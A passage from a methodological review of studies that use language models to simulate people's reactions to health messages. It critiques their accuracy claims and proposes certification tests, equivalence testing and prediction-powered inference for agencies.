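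The twins look better when the ratings are reduced to negative, neutral and positive. The best twin then predicted 75% of the wording ratings correctly. But GPT-4o-mini predicted 69% correctly without being given any earlier ratings, even though its kappa on the five-point scale was almost zero. Most smokers liked most of the messages, so a model could do well by nearly always predicting a positive rating.

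None of the baselines used the person's own average rating. The regression and the forest had only personal characteristics, such as age and cigarettes per day, so they couldn't account for one smoker rating everything 5 and another rating everything 3. The twins could, because they had earlier ratings from the same person. If each person gave one rating to 60% of messages, a second to 30% and a third to 10%, copying a randomly chosen earlier rating would be right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), whatever the message said. In the study, twins with one earlier rating were about as accurate as twins with seven. Since one rating reveals little about which kinds of message a person prefers, this suggests that the twins mainly picked up how generously each person rated.

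The basic prompt without earlier ratings also included an instruction to favor extreme ratings when a message strongly fitted or clashed with the person, and not to default to the middle. The twins' prompt did not. Since people rarely chose the lowest ratings, the instruction may have put the models without earlier ratings at a disadvantage.

Han and colleagues then tested a use closer to an agency's needs. They selected the 5 to 25 messages with the highest predicted ratings and checked how people had rated them. These messages had higher human ratings than randomly chosen ones, and were less than half a point below messages selected using the human ratings themselves.

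However, half a point can be a large gap. Suppose 124 hypothetical messages had true averages with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 24 people rated each one, with a standard deviation of 1.1 among their ratings. The oracle's top five would then score about 0.8 points above the average message. About 0.3 points of that would be luck, because the oracle selects and scores messages using the same ratings. The gap between the model and the oracle necessarily narrowed as they selected more messages, because any two methods that select all 124 get the same average.

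Some of the advantage over random selection may come from differences in who rated each message. Different people rated each message, so some messages happened to get more generous raters. Those people's twins also predict higher ratings, which raises both the human and the predicted averages for these messages. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, this effect alone gives the messages' averages a standard deviation of about 0.16 points (0.8/√24). Researchers could remove it by subtracting each person's average from their ratings before ranking the messages.

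Han and colleagues hope the method will help personalize messages about smoking and other health behaviors. But they report no results by sex, race, income or education, and they say larger and more diverse samples are needed to find out whether the gains extend to different groups.

### Reactions to health posters

*PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results by group. Its dataset contains the reactions of 1,095 US residents to 37 posters on seven topics, including vaccination, smoking and mental health. Each person saw five posters and, for each one, rated eight emotions and their concern, motivation, perception of harm and openness to the recommended behavior, all from 1 to 9.

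The researchers fine-tuned two small open models that can process images, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested the models on eight posters left out of the training data. The table averages the results for the five kinds of question.

| | Exactly right | Within two points |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 16.5% | 65.6% |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 16.8% | 60.7% |
| Llama after fine-tuning | 40.1% | 82.2% |
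| Gemma before fine-tuning | 23.9% | 78.3% |
| Gemma after fine-tuning | 40.0% | 79.6% |

Being within two points is easy on a nine-point scale. A model that always answered 7 would count as right for everyone who answered between 5 and 9. For perception of harm, the random baseline was within two points 88.8% of the time, more often than fine-tuned Llama (85.4%) or Gemma (81.8%). Fine-tuning more than doubled Llama's score for exact answers, which is a more impressive gain.

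But even the exact scores are too optimistic for a new poster. Some test prompts included the person's other reactions to the same poster, such as how worried it made them. Qadri and colleagues measured how much this helped by giving the fine-tuned Llama different kinds of information:

| Information about the person | Exactly right | Within two points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 30.6% | 74.9% |
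| Personality and sense of control over life | 32.5% | 77.7% |
| All of these, with the poster | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| All of these, without the poster | 32.7% | 81.9% |
| Other reactions to the same poster | 78.1% | 95.9% |

An agency with a new poster doesn't have the reactions in the last row, so it should expect about 33% exact accuracy. Removing the poster from the model's input hardly changed that figure, and it increased the share of predictions within two points. Nearly all of the model's accuracy therefore came from information about people and how they use the scale, which can't help an agency choose between posters.

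The researchers argue that images matter, because removing them lowered exact accuracy from 77.6% to 57.3% when the prompt contained everything else. But in that test, the model with the image predicted people's concern exactly 98.6% of the time. When Park and colleagues' participants were asked the same questions two weeks later, they matched only about 80% of their own answers. An accuracy of 98.6% therefore suggests that the prompt practically contained the answer.

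Fine-tuning improved the results for some groups and worsened them for others. The table gives the percentage of answers within two points before and after fine-tuning, with only demographics and personality as inputs.

| Group | Responses | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–24 | 994 | 65.4 → 63.5 | 48.1 → 65.6 |
| Ages 25–34 | 3,867 | 68.4 → 64.7 | 55.3 → 65.6 |
| Ages 45–54 | 479 | 66.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 85.6 |
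| Ages 65 and over | 12 | 50.0 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 58.3 |
| Muslims | 612 | 62.9 → 67.7 | 51.0 → 68.8 |
| Agnostics | 24 | 91.7 → 62.5 | 70.8 → 54.2 |
| Nonbinary people | 36 | 88.9 → 58.3 | 72.2 → 52.8 |
| Everyone | 7,879 | 66.9 → 68.0 | 52.4 → 69.7 |

Random guessing would score about 52% here. This is lower than in the first table because emotions are harder to guess and make up eight of the 12 ratings per poster. Before fine-tuning, Llama therefore did no better than guessing.

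We can learn almost nothing from the smallest age groups. People aged 65 and over gave only 12 responses, as many as one person gives about one poster, and Llama's decline there was from eight correct to seven. Even the 479 responses from people aged 45 to 54 represent only about 40 viewings of a poster. Fine-tuning improved Llama's average accuracy but made it less even across ages. Among age groups with at least 100 responses, accuracy varied by 7 points before fine-tuning and by about 20 afterwards.

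Results were more encouraging when the researchers tested a fine-tuned Llama on three groups that they describe as unseen in training, including women aged 25 to 34 and non-Christian men. Accuracy within two points rose in all three groups, by 17 to 26 points. This gain is useful if an agency's data lack a group, though a model could achieve it by learning how people in general use the scale.

The models also had to judge which of two people had written a comment about a poster. After fine-tuning, Llama was right 51.7% of the time and Gemma 51.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results show little sign that the models had learned how one person's reactions differ from another's.

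The human data also have weaknesses. Qadri and colleagues recruited participants in five days through LinkedIn and a survey exchange site, and gave each a $10 gift card. After finding that the payment forms didn't match the completed surveys, they removed incomplete surveys, duplicate internet addresses and four people whose comments looked AI-generated, but some bogus respondents may remain. Of the 521 people in the test data, apparently only 42 were absent from the training data, so the study mainly tests performance on new posters rather than new people.

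The study also can't show treatment effects, because every participant saw posters. Participants did rate their concern and motivation before seeing the posters, so researchers could compare each person's predicted change with the actual change. The baseline for that test would be to predict no change.

### One favorite message for five attitudes

Personas can describe attitudes instead of demographics. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging*, Das, Bearfield and Mueller (2025) wrote five such personas, ranging from someone who vehemently opposes government health mandates to someone who fully complies. They used conjoint analysis, which presents pairs of messages made from interchangeable parts and calculates from people's choices how much each part matters. Their 153 messages about masks and social distancing combined 17 versions of the main text, three comparisons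 with other counties and three endings, one of which was a story of a county where following the rules had worked.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered as each persona and chose the more persuasive message in each pair. The researchers ran this task twice for every persona to check consistency. They then recruited 2,040 people through the survey platform Prolific and social media, asked them to pick the persona that best described them, and gave them the same task. For each persona, they ranked the 23 message parts once by the model's preferences and once by people's. They call the correlations between the rankings "very strong" and report that all five were statistically significant, but do not give the coefficients in the text.

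This result is better than most demographic personas achieve. Simulating one persona's answers cost about $15, compared with at least $1,200 for 400 people. Telling the model a person's attitude to mandates probably helps it more than telling it their age and income. But an agency would have to know who holds which attitude before it could send them different messages.

The study provides little evidence that the model can tell the five groups apart, because the main text mattered most to all of them and they all preferred the version with the most statistics. A model that ignored the personas and gave every group the same ranking could have matched each group well. A rule that always chose the longer message might also have done well, since the favorite version was among the longest. Das and colleagues tested neither baseline. Their summary says that strong opponents prefer minimal information,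 but this contradicts their finding that every group preferred the most detailed version.

The main text may seem important partly because of the study's design. Conjoint studies usually measure a part's importance by the gap between its best and worst versions, and this gap tends to be larger with 17 versions than with three. Even if the versions differed only by random noise of the same size, the main text would account for about half of the total importance. People and models could therefore agree on the most important part even if both chose at random.

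Choosing the more persuasive of two messages is also a kind of rating, and the study doesn't measure whether any message changed what people intended to do.

### How clear readers find medical text

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, tested newer models on a related task. Discharge summaries tell patients about their diagnosis, medication and follow-up care when they leave the hospital. Like health messages, they have to be clear to their readers, though they aren't meant to persuade. Ninety-nine people each read three of four summaries and answered eight questions about the information in each one and two about how clear or difficult they found it.

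GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions while playing personas that differed in education, sex and use of healthcare. For each question, the researchers measured how many answer options separated the model's most common answer from people's. For comparison, they measured the same distance between random halves of the people in each group.

| Average distance in answer options | Less education | More education |
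|---|---|---|
| Clarity, four models | 1.13 to 1.63 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Clarity, two halves of the people | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Information, four models | 0.66 to 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Information, two halves of the people | 0.44 | 0.36 |

On clarity, all the models were further from people than the two halves were from each other, and the excess was larger for people with less education, who may need clear text most. Sonnet had the largest gap between the education groups, with 1.63 for people with less education and 0.75 for people with more. But there were only two clarity questions on each of four summaries, so the gap is seven answer options in total, and a few questions could have produced it. On information, every model was slightly closer to people with more education, but for Sonnet and Opus the difference was only one answer option across 32 questions.

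A second measure, the average distance between a random answer from the model and a random answer from a person, gives a different result. For the clarity ratings of people with more education, Sonnet scored 0.85, which was lower, and so better, than the 0.93 between the two halves of that group. But the measure favors answers that bunch in the middle, so this doesn't mean that Sonnet imitated these people better than other people could.

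In a check on one long and difficult summary, people chose the third or fourth option for 23% of the clarity answers, but Sonnet and GPT-5.2 never did, even when asked to explain their reasoning first. Overall, the models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. An agency relying on them could release a leaflet without learning that some readers find it confusing.

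### A simulated society and a vaccine

People also talk to one another about health, which a survey of separate personas leaves out. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 Americans during a pandemic. Every simulated week, the agents read news and each other's posts, wrote a post, and rated their willingness to get vaccinated from 1 to 4, with 1 or 2 counted as hesitant.

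Before testing any policy, the researchers adjusted each model so that hesitancy started near 45%, the level in a real survey. Each agent gave a probability for each of the four answers, and the researchers transformed these with a setting called temperature, T:

new probability of answer i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all four answers).

In one example in the paper, the four answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, which makes the agent 20% likely to be hesitant. Setting T to 0.5 lowers this to 6%, and setting it to 2 raises it to 33%. As T increases further, all four answers become equally likely, so the figure approaches 50% whatever the agent's views. A match with the starting level of 45% therefore results from the adjustment and isn't evidence that the model understands vaccine hesitancy. Even with the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 remained more than 20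 points off. Hou and colleagues suspect a bias toward accepting vaccines and had to write prompts that told the agents to be stubborn when necessary.

With Llama 3.1, the best of several simulated curves differed from the hesitancy trend in the Facebook survey by an average of 2.8 points over 35 weeks. That survey overestimated vaccination by 17 points in May 2021, so a close match with it isn't necessarily a match with the public. The researchers also chose the best curve after comparing the results, and each simulation included only one policy, while the real country had many. They say the match is not conclusive.

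Hou and colleagues then compared the simulation's ranking of six policies with a ranking by 18 university researchers. The policies were cash incentives, community ambassadors and vaccine mandates, each in a weak and a strong version. Llama 3.1's ranking matched the experts' on the order of 13 of the 15 pairs, but with so few policies this could be chance (p = 0.056). Three of the pairs compared the weak and strong versions of the same policy, and Hou and colleagues had already excluded models that couldn't distinguish these. The experts' ranking was also only a forecast, and nobody measured the policies' actual effects.

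The closest thing to a message test compared agents given only favorable news with agents given only unfavorable news. Hesitancy moved in the expected direction in every model tested, but there was no human experiment to check the size of the change against.

### Effects on behavior in 62 countries

Researchers need an experiment with a control group to test whether models that give realistic answers also estimate effects accurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* uses a climate change experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions designed to change beliefs, support for climate policies, or action. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answered as the participants. These are small, older models, and climate isn't health, but the study measures action as well as opinions.

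On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person, slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of learning from human answers. Across countries, the error in individual answers was almost unrelated to the error in estimated effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

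The study also shows that choosing the prompt that best reproduces the answers of people who haven't seen a message can make estimates of the message's effect worse. An agency might choose a prompt this way because it has no treatment effects to check against when a message is new. In the climate data, this method favored a prompt containing the answers of similar people. That prompt made individual answers more accurate for all three models, but it made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

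Action was generally the hardest outcome to predict. When the researchers reversed the persuasive content of three interventions, GPT-4o-mini's estimated effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should, but its estimated effects on action changed in no consistent direction. The model also linked opinion and action too closely. The correlation between climate belief and action was 0.11 among people but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated answers, depending on the prompt. If a model makes the same mistake about vaccination, it will overestimate how many of the people convinced by a message will get vaccinated.

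### Which tests the health studies ran

The table covers the five studies of health material. "Passed" means the model beat the study's own benchmark or closely matched people's results, even if the study lacked a harder baseline. "Failed" under results by group means accuracy fell in some groups after fine-tuning, or the models matched people less well than other people from the same group did. None of the four studies that collected people's reactions used a probability panel, and none of the five tested measurement invariance. None compared a message's simulated treatment effect with its effect on people, which Ashokkumar and colleagues did for vaccination posts.

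| Study | Answers to single questions | Results by group | Ranking of messages | Treatment effect | Difference in effects between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, quitting messages | Passed | Not run | Passed | Not run | Not run |
| Qadri and colleagues, posters | Passed after fine-tuning | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Das and colleagues, COVID-19 messages | Not run | Passed | Passed | Not run | Not run |
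| Ma and colleagues, discharge summaries | Failed | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Hou and colleagues, vaccine policies | Not run (adjusted to match) | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

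## A procedure for certifying a model, and the use of one that falls short

An agency that wants to rely on a simulated panel must itself check the model's predicted effects against those measured in people. In published guidance, Rothschild and colleagues ask whether the model performs the intended task at all, how well it does so, whether small changes to the prompt or model alter the results, and whether repeated runs agree. They deliberately set no universal pass mark. The procedure below is a proposal for turning such guidance into a test that a model can pass or fail.

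### A proposed procedure

The agency first decides what it will use the model for, because a wrong answer costs more in some uses than in others.

| Use | What the model has to get right | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping weak drafts before a human test | A rough ranking | The agency may lose a good draft |
| Choosing a lead message with no human test | Treatment effects, including harmful ones | The campaign may do nothing or backfire |
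| Choosing a message for each group with no human test | Differences in effects between groups | Some groups get the wrong message |

In the first use, a human test still catches bad drafts that the model lets through. Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people entirely. The rest of the procedure has five steps.

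1. Write down the population, the kinds of message, the groups and the largest acceptable error in each result the agency plans to use. Rothschild and colleagues also want researchers to set thresholds before they use a model.
2. Collect human answers to new messages and keep them from anyone who adjusts the prompt. Rothschild and colleagues call for new test data for every task. The agency should use these data only once. If it tried ten prompts on them, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing undeservedly, at least one would pass 40% of the time.
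3. Compare the model with simple baselines, such as predicting the average effect of earlier messages. This comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested models against a demographic lookup table. They also advise reporting how often a model gives invalid answers, and never assuming that a larger model is safer.
4. Test each group separately, then test the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues recommend checking how errors about groups would change the decision. A model might pass for women and fail for young men, and the certificate should then cover only women.
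5. Repeat the test when the model, prompt, population or topic changes. Rothschild and colleagues warn that good performance on one task or date may not carry over to another.

The numerical pass marks, and the requirement to test differences in treatment effects, come from neither source.

The acceptable error should depend on the decision being made. If a campaign reaches 100,000 people, an error of 2 percentage points in a message's estimated effect means misjudging the number of people willing to get vaccinated by 2,000. If a difference of 2,000 people would lead an agency to cancel the campaign, the agency needs a stricter limit than 2 points.

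Between tests, the agency can regularly run the model on a fixed set of old messages, as Rothschild and colleagues suggest. This check needs no respondents. If the answers change, the company has probably altered the model. Even if they don't, public opinion may have changed, so the certificate also needs an expiry date. Rothschild and colleagues also warn against relying on one language model to grade another, partly because language models tend to prefer text that language models wrote.

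### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show agreement

If a company reports "no significant difference" between its model's ratings and people's, that is weak evidence that the two match, because a comparison with a small human panel can miss large errors. In the earlier example of 24 raters whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error was 0.22 points, so a model that rates messages 0.4 points too high would go undetected more than half the time. A company could make its model more likely to pass by recruiting fewer people.

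An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. It assumes that the model is off by at least the limit, here 0.2 points, and the model passes only if the data rule that out in both directions. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies between −0.2 and +0.2. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a model whose error is as large as the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

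| People | Measured difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.30 | −0.07 to 0.67 | No | Not shown |
| 260 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | Yes | Yes |

The first row would pass the company's test even though the model could be two-thirds of a point too high. The last row would fail even though the error is too small to matter.

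The number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing a model that is exactly right is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 1.1² / 0.2² ≈ 260.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing a good model, which splits evenly between measuring it as too high and measuring it as too low. The agency needs 260 raters for each group and each message. If the model is really 0.1 points too high, which is still acceptable, the agency needs about 750. With 81 raters or fewer, the interval is wider than the limits and no model can pass.

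Adding more simulated answers doesn't reduce the number of human raters needed. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents the ability to add responses at almost no cost as a key advantage, and proves that a test's power never falls as the sample grows. But the calculation above already treats the model's average as exact, so all 260 raters are needed because people's ratings differ.

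Passing this test doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. If the model can be off by 0.2 points on each of two drafts, it can reverse their order whenever people's averages are less than 0.4 points apart. In the earlier example, where drafts' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of pairs would be that close. An agency that wants a ranking should therefore test whether the model ranks drafts correctly.

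Testing a treatment effect takes more people, because it compares two averages. With the same limit and standard deviation, the agency needs about 520 people who see the message and 520 who don't. If the outcome is a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, and the limit is 3 percentage points, the agency needs about 4,800 people in each condition. Testing the difference in effects between two equal-sized groups against the same limit takes four times as many people in total.

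### Why the agency has to sample messages

By the time the model passes for one message, 260 people in each group have rated that message, so the agency no longer needs a model to predict their average. Certification is useful only if passing on some messages is evidence of how well the model predicts ratings of messages that nobody has tested.

The tested messages are a sample, so the model's pass rate on them has sampling error. Let p be the share of all future messages on which the model would pass. If the tested messages are a random draw, the chance of passing on all 20 of 20 is p²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. A model with a perfect score on 20 messages could therefore still fail on about one future message in seven.

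| Messages passed | Pass rate could be as low as (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Requiring a perfect score also rejects good models. If a model that is exactly right has an 80% chance of passing on each message, its chance of passing on all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 530 raters per message and group instead of 260, or 10,600 ratings per group.

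An agency needs fewer ratings to estimate how large the model's errors usually are. Suppose 100 people rate each of 40 messages, and the differences between the model's averages and theirs are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.11 (1.1/√100). Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.20² − 0.11²), or about 0.17, for the model's own errors. If these errors are roughly normally distributed, the model is off by more than 0.2 points on nearly a quarter of messages. This estimate takes 4,000 ratings per group, and the agency can then decide whether to accept that error rate.

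These calculations assume that the tested messages resemble the future ones. Twenty versions of one slogan provide little more evidence than a single message, and tests on flu messages provide little evidence about HPV messages. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, apply here an old argument from psychology that researchers should treat the material in a study as a sample, because they usually want their conclusions to hold for other material of the same type.

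One solution is to define every message in advance. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Manning and Horton, who randomly sampled scenarios and split them into two sets. They used one set to find the best prompts and the other to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy is valid for the defined population of scenarios even if the model has memorized some of them. An agency could do the same with messages built from interchangeable parts, like the 153 COVID-19 messages in the study of attitude personas. The certificate would then cover any combination of those parts, but not a message that uses a new idea.

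### Whether a test can justify replacing people

Hullman and colleagues doubt that any test of this kind can justify treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones. They say researchers commonly show that a model matches people in some settings and then use it alone in related ones. Drawing on econometrics, they set out two conditions that would make this safe.

The first is that the model's training data include no material from the population the researcher wants to generalize to. Otherwise a good test result may reflect memorization. Few studies check this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which compared models with human forecasters on new scenarios.

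The second condition is harder to meet. The model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even an average error of zero doesn't guarantee this, because opposite errors with and without the message can cancel out in the average. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labeled data with 90% accuracy, but a regression using those labels gave estimates biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher who could be confident of meeting the second condition would no longer need the model's simulated responses.

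This is a strong argument against certifying a model on one result and using it for another, such as checking average ratings and then relying on simulated effects. It is weaker against the procedure above, which takes a random sample of the messages the agency will use the model for and tests the same result the agency will rely on. Hullman and colleagues accept that random sampling and held-out data give a valid estimate of a model's accuracy. But the estimate is an error rate across many messages, so the model may still be wrong about the next one. A scientist testing a theory usually wants a stronger guarantee, though this one might be enough for a health department that now relies on a colleague's judgment.

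The dispute also depends on what the answers are for. Recht distinguishes a forecast, which predicts a quantity that someone will later count, from a measurement, which has to correspond to something that exists now. By this distinction, an estimate of how many more people a message will persuade to book a vaccination is a forecast, and a series of experiments can show how good a model's forecasts are. An estimate of how much young adults trust doctors has to be a measurement, and a model's prediction of the survey result is made without asking any young adults. Recht calls language models excellent at prediction, but sees no reason to believe that digital twins are accurate simulations of people. He also asks whether the online panel is right when it disagrees with the model. An experiment that records actual vaccinations would partly answer that question, because it doesn't depend on people's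 own reports.

*Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes conditions that Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, and his team have proposed for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Under the first condition, parties shouldn't use simulations to learn how people feel or make sense of politics, because a simulation has no silences, embarrassment or body language to observe. They may use them to help decide what to do, including which message to try, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. The risk ranges from almost none for an internal brainstorm to too much for a decision to enter an alliance. Choosing drafts for a human test is nearly as safe as a brainstorm. Running a vaccine campaign on simulated results alone is riskier, since a message that backfires may be hard to take back.

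Novelli considers personas that a chatbot invents the weakest kind of simulation. Twins of real individuals may be the most accurate, but they raise the most legal and computational problems, so he prefers simulated populations that match the statistical makeup of a real one. Since a demographic match doesn't make the answers right, an agency should test the answers to judge how closely a simulation matches the real population.

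Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, warns that if leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it back to the public, the simulation may start to shape opinion. No accuracy test would detect this problem. She also points out that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly.

### What professional codes require

Professional codes now cover simulated respondents, but they regulate disclosure and set no minimum accuracy. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves the words "participant" and "respondent" for human beings and tells members not to use "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated data. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists both rules as new.

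Members who release results with simulated answers must explain how they generated the answers, identify them as AI-generated and give the number of human responses. They must also state at which steps and how researchers checked the AI's output. If they don't know, they must say so. Rothschild and colleagues, whose task force drafted the disclosure rules, recommend against reporting the number of simulated respondents, because it is a poor indicator of data quality. For studies that others should be able to reproduce, they suggest also disclosing the model version, the prompts and settings such as temperature.

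The ICC/Esomar (2025) international code, published by the International Chamber of Commerce and a worldwide association of researchers, focuses more on the buyer. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was. They must also be open about gaps in how well the research represents the target group. If synthetic data played a significant role in published findings, both researcher and client must disclose it. Clients can ask for independent checks of data quality, so a health agency could have someone else run the held-out test. The code is mandatory for Esomar's members, and more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognize it.

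Only the American Insights Association's guidance comes close to requiring a test. Courtright, in *Code in Action*, interprets the association's code as a ban on presenting synthetic data as equivalent to human answers "without appropriate validation", though she doesn't define what is appropriate. She also notes that people who answered a survey may not expect a company to build simulated respondents from their answers. An agency that wants digital twins of its panel members should check what they consented to.

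A company can follow all these rules and still sell a model that ranks messages no better than chance. But an agency can learn from the disclosures what it is buying and which questions to ask about the human data behind the model.

### Screening drafts with a model that fails

A model that fails certification can still help an agency choose which drafts to test on people. Suppose the agency has 20 drafts and can afford to test five, and the model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the drafts' true effects. If the predictions and true effects are both roughly normally distributed, the five drafts with the highest predictions will be about 0.6 standard deviations better on average than five chosen at random. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, this gain is 1.2 points. The best of the 20 drafts will be among the five about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a random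 choice.

The agency would still lose its best draft in about four batches out of ten. Whether this is acceptable depends on how it would otherwise choose drafts. An experienced communications team might do as well as the model, so the fair comparison is with the five drafts that team would pick.

Hullman and colleagues also warn that because most messages have small effects, even a small bias in the model can produce many false leads. They cite a study in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and missed two of the smaller ones. They expect a model's ranking to be less informative than it looks, and suggest that researchers publish their simulated rankings with the human results to find out how much less.

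An agency can collect this evidence as it works by including in every human test one or two drafts chosen at random from those the model rejected. Otherwise, it would not find out whether it was discarding good drafts. After ten campaigns, it would have human results for 10 to 20 rejected drafts. If these worked about as well as the drafts the model selected, the agency should stop using the model.

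It also has to keep simulated answers out of the final results. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) did this in a study of disaster preparedness. It tested seven ways of predicting 189 people's answers from their demographics, to help improve a questionnaire before it went to respondents. The simulated answers could influence the questions and the analysis plan, but never entered the dataset.

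### Correcting the model with a small human sample

An agency can also combine simulated and human answers in one estimate. The method, prediction-powered inference, remains valid even if the model is biased, because human answers correct the model. Suppose n people rate a message, and the model predicts each person's rating from their background. The model also predicts ratings for a much larger number, N, of personas drawn from the same population. The estimate is

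H + λ × (M_all − M_same),

where H is the people's average rating, M_same is the model's average prediction for those same people, and M_all is its average prediction for the N personas. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose 100 people give a message an average rating of 3.6. The model predicted an average of 4.1 for these people and predicts 4.0 for 10,000 personas. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.6 + (4.0 − 4.1) = 3.5. The model's predictions are about half a point too high, but this error is in both of its averages and cancels. The remaining difference of 0.1 is weak evidence that the 100 people happened to give slightly higher ratings than the population would, and the estimate corrects for that.

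How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings. When N is very large, M_all has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ² + λ²s² − 2λrσs) / n,

where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and s is that of the predictions. This is smallest when λ = rσ/s, which leaves σ²(1 − r²)/n. People alone would give σ²/n, so the best-case gain is a factor of 1/(1 − r²).

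| Correlation r | 100 people do the work of | People needed to match 1,000 without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 960 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 360 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this limit and formulas for smaller N. For example, with r = 0.5 and only 100 personas, 100 people give an estimate as precise as 114 people would without personas, compared with 133 at the limit.

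How much a model's predictions add to a human sample depends on their correlation with individual answers among people who saw the same message, and this correlation is low. In the studies of twins and demographic personas, it was typically between 0.20 and 0.28, enough to make 100 people as informative as 104 to 109. Actual gains have been similar or slightly larger. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which was equivalent to recruiting at most 1,275 more people. Another study, which started with 100 human answers, increased its effective sample size by up to 14%.

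The method above could be improved partly by using more of the model's output. A model may predict an average of 3 both for someone who is sure to answer 3 and for someone equally likely to answer 1 or 5, and the method treats these two people alike. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes a version that uses the full predicted distribution of answers.

To estimate a treatment effect, the agency has to make the correction separately for people who saw the message and people who didn't. Suppose the model is 0.3 points too high without the message and 0.7 too high with it. A single correction of 0.5 would leave the effect 0.4 points too large. Estimates for different groups of people also need separate corrections. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) raises this problem of unequal errors and shows that survey statisticians have used the basic method since the 1970s, so agencies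 can draw on decades of work on designing the samples it requires.

A poorly chosen λ can make the estimate less precise than one from people alone. Suppose r is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.1 for people's ratings and 0.8 for the predictions. Setting λ to 1 then makes an estimate from 100 people only as precise as one from about 81 people without predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) warns of this loss when researchers don't calibrate predictions against human answers. The predictions must also use only information from before the experiment. A model given information about who had seen the message, or how they answered, could bias the result.

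The same study found that, in an experiment on a technology platform, a model's predictions added little once researchers knew each person's outcome from before the experiment. This could also happen in message testing if the agency asks people the same question before and after the message. To help, a model would then have to predict what the earlier answers don't, such as who will change their mind.

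When the same people rate two messages, the relevant r for comparing the messages is the correlation between the predicted and actual *difference* in each person's ratings. Chen, Guo and Li point out that this can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either rating alone. A model that predicts who rates everything generously, but not which message each person prefers, would improve the estimate of each message's average rating but would not improve the comparison.

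Researchers are adapting the method to experiments of this kind. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes trials in which the model makes predictions for everyone but only some people answer. It provides unbiased estimators of the average treatment effect and software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports more power to detect differences in effects between people, in simulations based on a real trial. The gain is useful where samples are hardest to afford, but it is limited. With r = 0.5 in every group and condition, a comparison that needed 50,000 people would still need 37,500.

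The method also needs human answers to each message, so it can't evaluate one that no person has seen. It can reduce the cost of a human test but can't replace the test. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to estimate the model's bias reliably might be just as happy using those answers alone. They see a better case for combining human and model answers when precision matters a great deal and budgets are tight, and give health interventions as an example.

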